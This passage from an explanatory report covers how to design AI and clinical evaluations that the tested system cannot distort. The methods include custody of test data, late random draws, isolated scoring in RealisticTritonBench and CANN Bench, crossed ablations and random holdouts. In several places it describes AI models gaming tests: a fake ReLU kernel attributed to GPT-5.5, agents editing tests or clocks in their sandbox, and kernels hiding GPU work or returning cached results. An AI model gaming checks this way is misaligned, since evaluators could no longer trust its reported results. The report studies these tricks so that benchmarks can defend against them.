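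Organisers can limit this by restricting submissions. NIST accepts one submission from each participant every four months on its main face recognition tracks. *TriALS* (2026), a competition to outline liver lesions in CT scans, allowed three submissions on validation data and one on the final test. To guard against organisers with a stake in the result, it had a separate team create and hold the test labels, and it gave teams connected with the organisers the same limits as everyone else.

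Under custody, the organiser has to run the systems. *SimLab* (2025) lists maintenance, operation and cost as the main drawbacks. The 2025 round of SMT-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that solve logical problems, took 9.98 years of processor time, according to the contest's 2026 rules. The organisers reduced the number of problems for 2026, partly to leave time for checking the results.

Developers also have to package their software, which may discourage some. When two language-processing competitions used TIRA in 2023, 71 of the 171 registered teams submitted software. Teams often register without competing, though, so these figures don't show how many dropped out because of the extra work.

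A more serious weakness is that the organiser's own pipeline may be faulty. Chen's τ-bench harness would have given the same wrong scores even if an organiser had run it in secret. For *TUS-REC2024* (2025), a three-dimensional ultrasound competition, two organisers independently tested every submission. This can catch a mistake by one of them, but not an error in scoring code they both use.

Full custody is also impossible if a developer will run its AI model only on its own servers. The organiser then has to send the questions there, so they are no longer secret after the first test.

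### Controlling when the data appear

Organisers can avoid relying on secrecy by choosing the test values after developers have submitted their systems. One year, SMT-COMP set June 27 as the deadline for final programs, and three days later the organisers used the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index to compute the random seed for the contest's tools. Because that value didn't exist at the deadline, entrants couldn't fit their programs to it. Using the index also kept the organisers from picking a seed that favoured someone, and anyone can check the seed by looking up the index. Entrants to SMT-COMP (2026) also had to archive their final programs publicly so that others could reproduce the results.

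Drawing test inputs late protects their individual values but not the range they come from. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, which failed only on negative inputs, would have passed on fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, however late the evaluator drew them. The inputs have to cover the conditions in which the system should work, which here include negative numbers.

Sometimes a test's answers are already public. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) describes a contest to identify malicious edits to Wikidata, an open database. Wikidata's published history shows what happened after each edit, so a file covering a long period would have revealed many of the answers. The organisers instead streamed the edits to each program in order, which stopped it from looking far ahead. However, a team that guessed the test period could still have built the public history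 into its program beforehand.

### Scoring from outside the product

Under custody, the developer has no access to the test, but the submitted program still has to run on the test inputs. Isolation prevents that program from accessing the software that computes its score.

*Real2SimLab* (2026), a platform for methods that build simulations from real data, divides each task into a visible folder and a hidden one. The method works in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that never contains the hidden folder. The platform rejects a task if its visible folder contains hidden content, the names of hidden files or symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files elsewhere. When the method has finished, the platform freezes the program it produced, reruns that program offline and scores the rerun. An agent that edited a test or a clock in its sandbox would gain nothing, because the scored run happens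 outside it.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) applies isolation to GPU kernels. Its 31 tasks come from real changes to three widely used AI frameworks. A language model writes a kernel, and the harness installs it in the framework in place of the original. After the kernel's unit tests, the harness measures the accuracy of a complete AI model that uses the kernel. A separate program then sends requests to that model and records how long the first token and each later token take to arrive.

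This timing method prevents a kernel from seeming faster by hiding work in another GPU queue, because the outside program keeps timing until it receives the response. Returning an old result from memory is also unlikely to work, because the model uses the kernel's output in its next calculation, thousands of times over, and wrong numbers soon make its answers worse. The timing and accuracy programs run in their own processes, where the kernel can't replace their functions.

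A task counts as a success if the kernel does as well as the original on the unit tests, doesn't reduce the model's accuracy and reaches at least 0.98 times the original's speed on both timing measures. Across five language models, the kernels passed every unit test on 43.23% of tasks but succeeded on only 18.71%. Huang and colleagues trace the gap to slow code and small numerical errors, so it isn't a measure of cheating. One kernel added numbers in an unpredictable order and rounded them differently from the original. These tiny errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps until the model did worse on a mathematics test.

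The argument that the benchmark resists cheating is convincing, but it is based on the benchmark's design rather than on attempted attacks. Running the evaluation in a separate process offers little protection if the tested program has permission to change that process's files.

Measuring the whole product makes the test less sensitive to changes in the kernel's speed. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, doubling its speed makes the response only about 2.6% faster. A replacement kernel that took 40% longer than the original would still meet the 0.98 threshold.

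*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures individual kernels on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It gives credit for speed only if the harness validates the output and confirms that the submitted kernel performed the computation on the chip. A program that gets its answer from an existing library therefore earns nothing for speed. The harness tests each operation in a fresh process so that nothing carries over from the previous one.

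The speed score depends on the candidate's time, the time of the existing implementation and the shortest time the hardware allows:

speed score = (existing − limit) / [(candidate − limit) + (existing − limit)]

If the existing implementation takes 10 microseconds and the limit is 2, a candidate that takes 10 scores 0.5 and one that takes 4 scores 0.8. A candidate that took 1 microsecond would score above 1, and the evaluators would review the result. Speed makes up 50% of the total score, correct answers 30%, and code that compiles 20%. A program that uses a library could therefore keep up to half the points unless the evaluators also reject it for breaking the rules.

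Each operation has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, which vary the size of the data and the range of values. The public cases must include ranges symmetric around zero, so the fake ReLU kernel would have failed.

The protection has gaps. A second trial with fresh inputs would catch a program that stores its first answer, but it is off by default. Reviewers have to inspect precompiled code by hand, and the harness restricts kernels that use several queues because it can't yet monitor them reliably. The design is careful but has little public evidence behind it so far. Gao and colleagues report no scores for AI models, and the leaderboard that would use the hidden cases hadn't opened when their paper appeared.

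### Testing each core with each preprocessing step

An evaluator can find out which part of a product produced its score by testing each core system with and without each preprocessing step. Isolation doesn't show this. The smallest version has two systems and one step, which makes four tests. The table shows invented viewer ratings, from 0 to 100, of each decoded video compared with the original.

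| | Without denoising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 70 | 78 |
| Encoder B | 74 | 76 |

Suppose A comes with a denoiser and B doesn't. A customer who compares the two products will see A win by 78 to 74. But B is 4 points better when neither encoder has the denoiser, and A is 2 points better when both have it. Denoising adds 8 points to A and 2 to B, and the difference between those gains is the interaction:

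interaction = (78 − 70) − (76 − 74) = 6

If the interaction were zero, the gap between the encoders would be the same with and without denoising. On average, denoising adds 5 points and B beats A by 1, but these averages are misleading because a customer who can denoise the video first should choose A.

The interaction also means that the share of A's 4-point lead that comes from denoising can't be determined exactly. Switching from B to A loses 4 points, and adding the denoiser then gains 8. Adding the denoiser to B first gains 2 points, and switching to A then gains another 2. Because the gain from denoising depends on the order of the changes, the evaluator should publish all four scores.

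Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If each rating in the table has an independent standard error of 1 point, the average effect of denoising also has a standard error of 1 point, but the interaction has a standard error of 2. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many ratings. Using the same videos and viewers in all four tests usually makes the estimates more precise.

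Tam and colleagues used a larger design of this kind to compare six ways of managing an AI agent's memory, testing each with three language models. The best, called folding, gives the model a short digest of every earlier attempt and lets it reopen the full record of any of them. The table shows the average speedup of the models' GPU kernels.

| Model | Baseline | With folding | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
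| gpt-oss-120b | 1.17 | 1.29 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.46 | 1.74 | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.16 | 2.34 | 8.3% |

Folding helped all three models, but an evaluator who had tested only Luna would have overestimated its benefit for the other two. The size of an interaction also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage or absolute terms. Sol gained less than gpt-oss-120b in percentage terms but more in absolute speedup (0.18 against 0.12).

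SMT-COMP's rules apply a simpler version of the idea to teams that build on someone else's program. If a team's additions contribute little, the original program gets the credit for the success.

The number of tests grows quickly. Testing five encoders without preprocessing and with each of five preprocessing steps alone requires 30 tests, and each encoder may need new settings for each step.

An evaluator can't split a closed product this way but can give its rivals comparable help. If a closed encoder scores 77, it beats B alone by 3 points but B with the denoiser by only 1. The evaluator can also compare the encoders on source videos without noise. If the closed encoder's lead disappears, it probably came from denoising, although the encoder itself may also perform differently on clean video. Neither test isolates the core, so both still measure the whole product.

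### Scoring every assigned case

An evaluator can stop a system from influencing which cases count by fixing the list of test cases before any system runs and scoring every case on it. Clinical researchers follow the same principle in intention-to-treat analysis, where they count each patient in their assigned group even if the patient never received the treatment.

Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to surgery and 100 to drugs. Ten of the surgery patients die while waiting for their operation, and nine die after it. Nineteen patients in the drug group die.

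| Method of counting | Deaths, surgery | Deaths, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| By assigned group | 19/100 = 19% | 19/100 = 19% |
| Leaving out patients who had no operation | 9/90 = 10% | 19/100 = 19% |
| By treatment received | 9/90 = 10% | 29/110 = 26% |

Only the first method compares the groups that random assignment created. The others make surgery look better because patients had to survive the wait to count as surgery patients. An evaluator who leaves out an AI agent's timed-out runs makes the same mistake.

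It is easier to score a system on every test case when the evaluator keeps the cases private and runs the system itself. In *The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge* (2025), a competition to align brain scans, each team submitted one program and the organisers ran it on every private test case, so they expected no missing results. A program can still crash on a scan, so the evaluator needs a rule for handling failures before the test begins.

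Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. *TUS-REC2024* let teams fix and resubmit programs that failed to run because of problems such as the wrong file format. An evaluator can also rerun cases interrupted by a power cut. For fairness, every system should be allowed the same number of retries, and whoever approves them shouldn't know the scores.

An evaluator who scores every case will still lack outcomes that nobody observed, such as the health of a patient who has moved away. The list of cases also has to be independent of the systems being evaluated. For example, the models that filtered questions for Humanity's Last Exam would still be at a disadvantage if the evaluator scored every question that remained.

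### Leaving some cases to chance

When people act on a system's predictions, the evaluator needs some cases that the system didn't influence, which a random holdout provides. The system still makes a prediction for each case in the holdout, but nobody acts on it, and the evaluator later compares the prediction with the outcome.

For example, a lender's algorithm might refuse 10,000 applicants. The lender approves 200 of them at random anyway, and 120 repay. This suggests that about 60% of the refused applicants, or 6,000 people, would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Because the lender chose the 200 at random, the estimate needs no assumptions about why the algorithm refused people. However, the lender loses money on the 80 defaults, which may also harm the borrowers.

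The ethical objection is much stronger in medicine. In the earlier heart attack example, patients had a 30% risk, which treatment would halve. A holdout of 1,000 untreated patients would measure the untreated risk to within about 3 percentage points, but about 150 of them would have heart attacks that treatment would have prevented. An evaluation can't justify that harm if doctors already know the treatment works.

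A less harmful holdout withholds the prediction and leaves the treatment to the doctor. Suppose doctors would treat 60% of these patients on their own judgement, but all of them after seeing the model's warning. The holdout would then have about 210 heart attacks, compared with 150 if doctors had seen the warnings. This design measures the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without treatment, but it does show whether the model helps. It is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows whether the model helps.

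Before introducing a predictive model, a hospital can run it without showing doctors its predictions, so patients get the same care they would have had without it. But the results become outdated as patients and treatments change. Alternatively, several hospitals can introduce the model in a random order, with those still waiting used as the comparison. Every hospital eventually gets the model, but the comparison ends when the last one does.

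Evaluators can also randomise only the patients whose predicted risk is close to the threshold for treatment, where doctors are least sure what to do. If they cannot randomise anyone, they can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from their treatment. Both methods provide little evidence about patients far from the threshold.

A holdout can also fail because doctors learn from the model and change how they treat everyone. Randomising whole clinics reduces this problem, but patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

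1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02, the study needs about twice as many patients.

### References made without the system

When the reference is a measurement or a human judgement, the evaluator can keep it independent by controlling what goes into it. A weather service could leave randomly chosen stations out of its analysis and use them only to score forecasts. It should leave out whole stations rather than single readings, because a thermometer that always reads too warm would still affect the analysis through its other readings. This makes the analysis slightly less accurate, and the remaining stations may still share a fault with the ones left out if they use the same type of thermometer.

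People who write reference answers should finish before they see any system's output. If they later review their answers, they should review all of them or a random sample, not just the cases that one system failed.

An evaluator who is short of time may want to test whether showing labellers a system's suggestions does much harm, but this takes a large experiment. Suppose that, on cases the system gets wrong, labellers give the same wrong answer 10% of the time when working alone and 15% of the time when they see its suggestions. The evaluator needs about 680 such cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the system is wrong a tenth of the time, each group has to label about 6,800 cases.

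For qualities that no instrument measures, such as how good a video looks, the evaluator can ask people to compare two outputs without knowing which system produced them. The order should be random, and the outputs should have the same format so that nothing identifies their source. If people prefer one system in a share 0.5 + d of comparisons, the number of independent comparisons needed for the same 80% chance of detection is roughly

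n ≈ 2 / d²

| True preference for the better system | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |
| 52% | 5,000 |

Ten people judging the same 80 videos don't provide 800 independent comparisons, because their answers partly depend on the same videos. Blinding doesn't help reviewers notice omissions. Someone comparing two translations of a medicine leaflet may prefer the more fluent one even if it leaves out a warning, so reviewers also need to see the original text.

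### Choosing a design

Evaluators often need to combine designs because a test can be vulnerable in several ways. The table lists, for each kind of alteration, a design that prevents it or isolates its effect.

| Alteration | Design | Main cost | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the inputs or fits the system to the test | The organiser holds the data, runs the system and draws test values after submission | Computing time and packaging work | Who held the data, how many submissions each team made and when the draw took place |
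| The system changes the scoring software | Separate scoring of a frozen product | Engineering work and less sensitivity to small parts | What the system could read and change |
| Preprocessing earns credit for the core | Every core tested with every step | Many more tests | The score of each combination, or a label for the whole product |
| The system affects which cases count | A fixed list with every case scored | Failures unrelated to quality may count | Cases assigned and missing, and the rules for failures and retries |
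| Predictions change the outcomes | A random holdout | Possible harm or financial loss | The holdout's size, how the evaluator chose it and how its members were treated |
| References follow the system's output | Separate instruments or blinded people | More measurements and expert time | Who saw which outputs, and the number of independent judgements |
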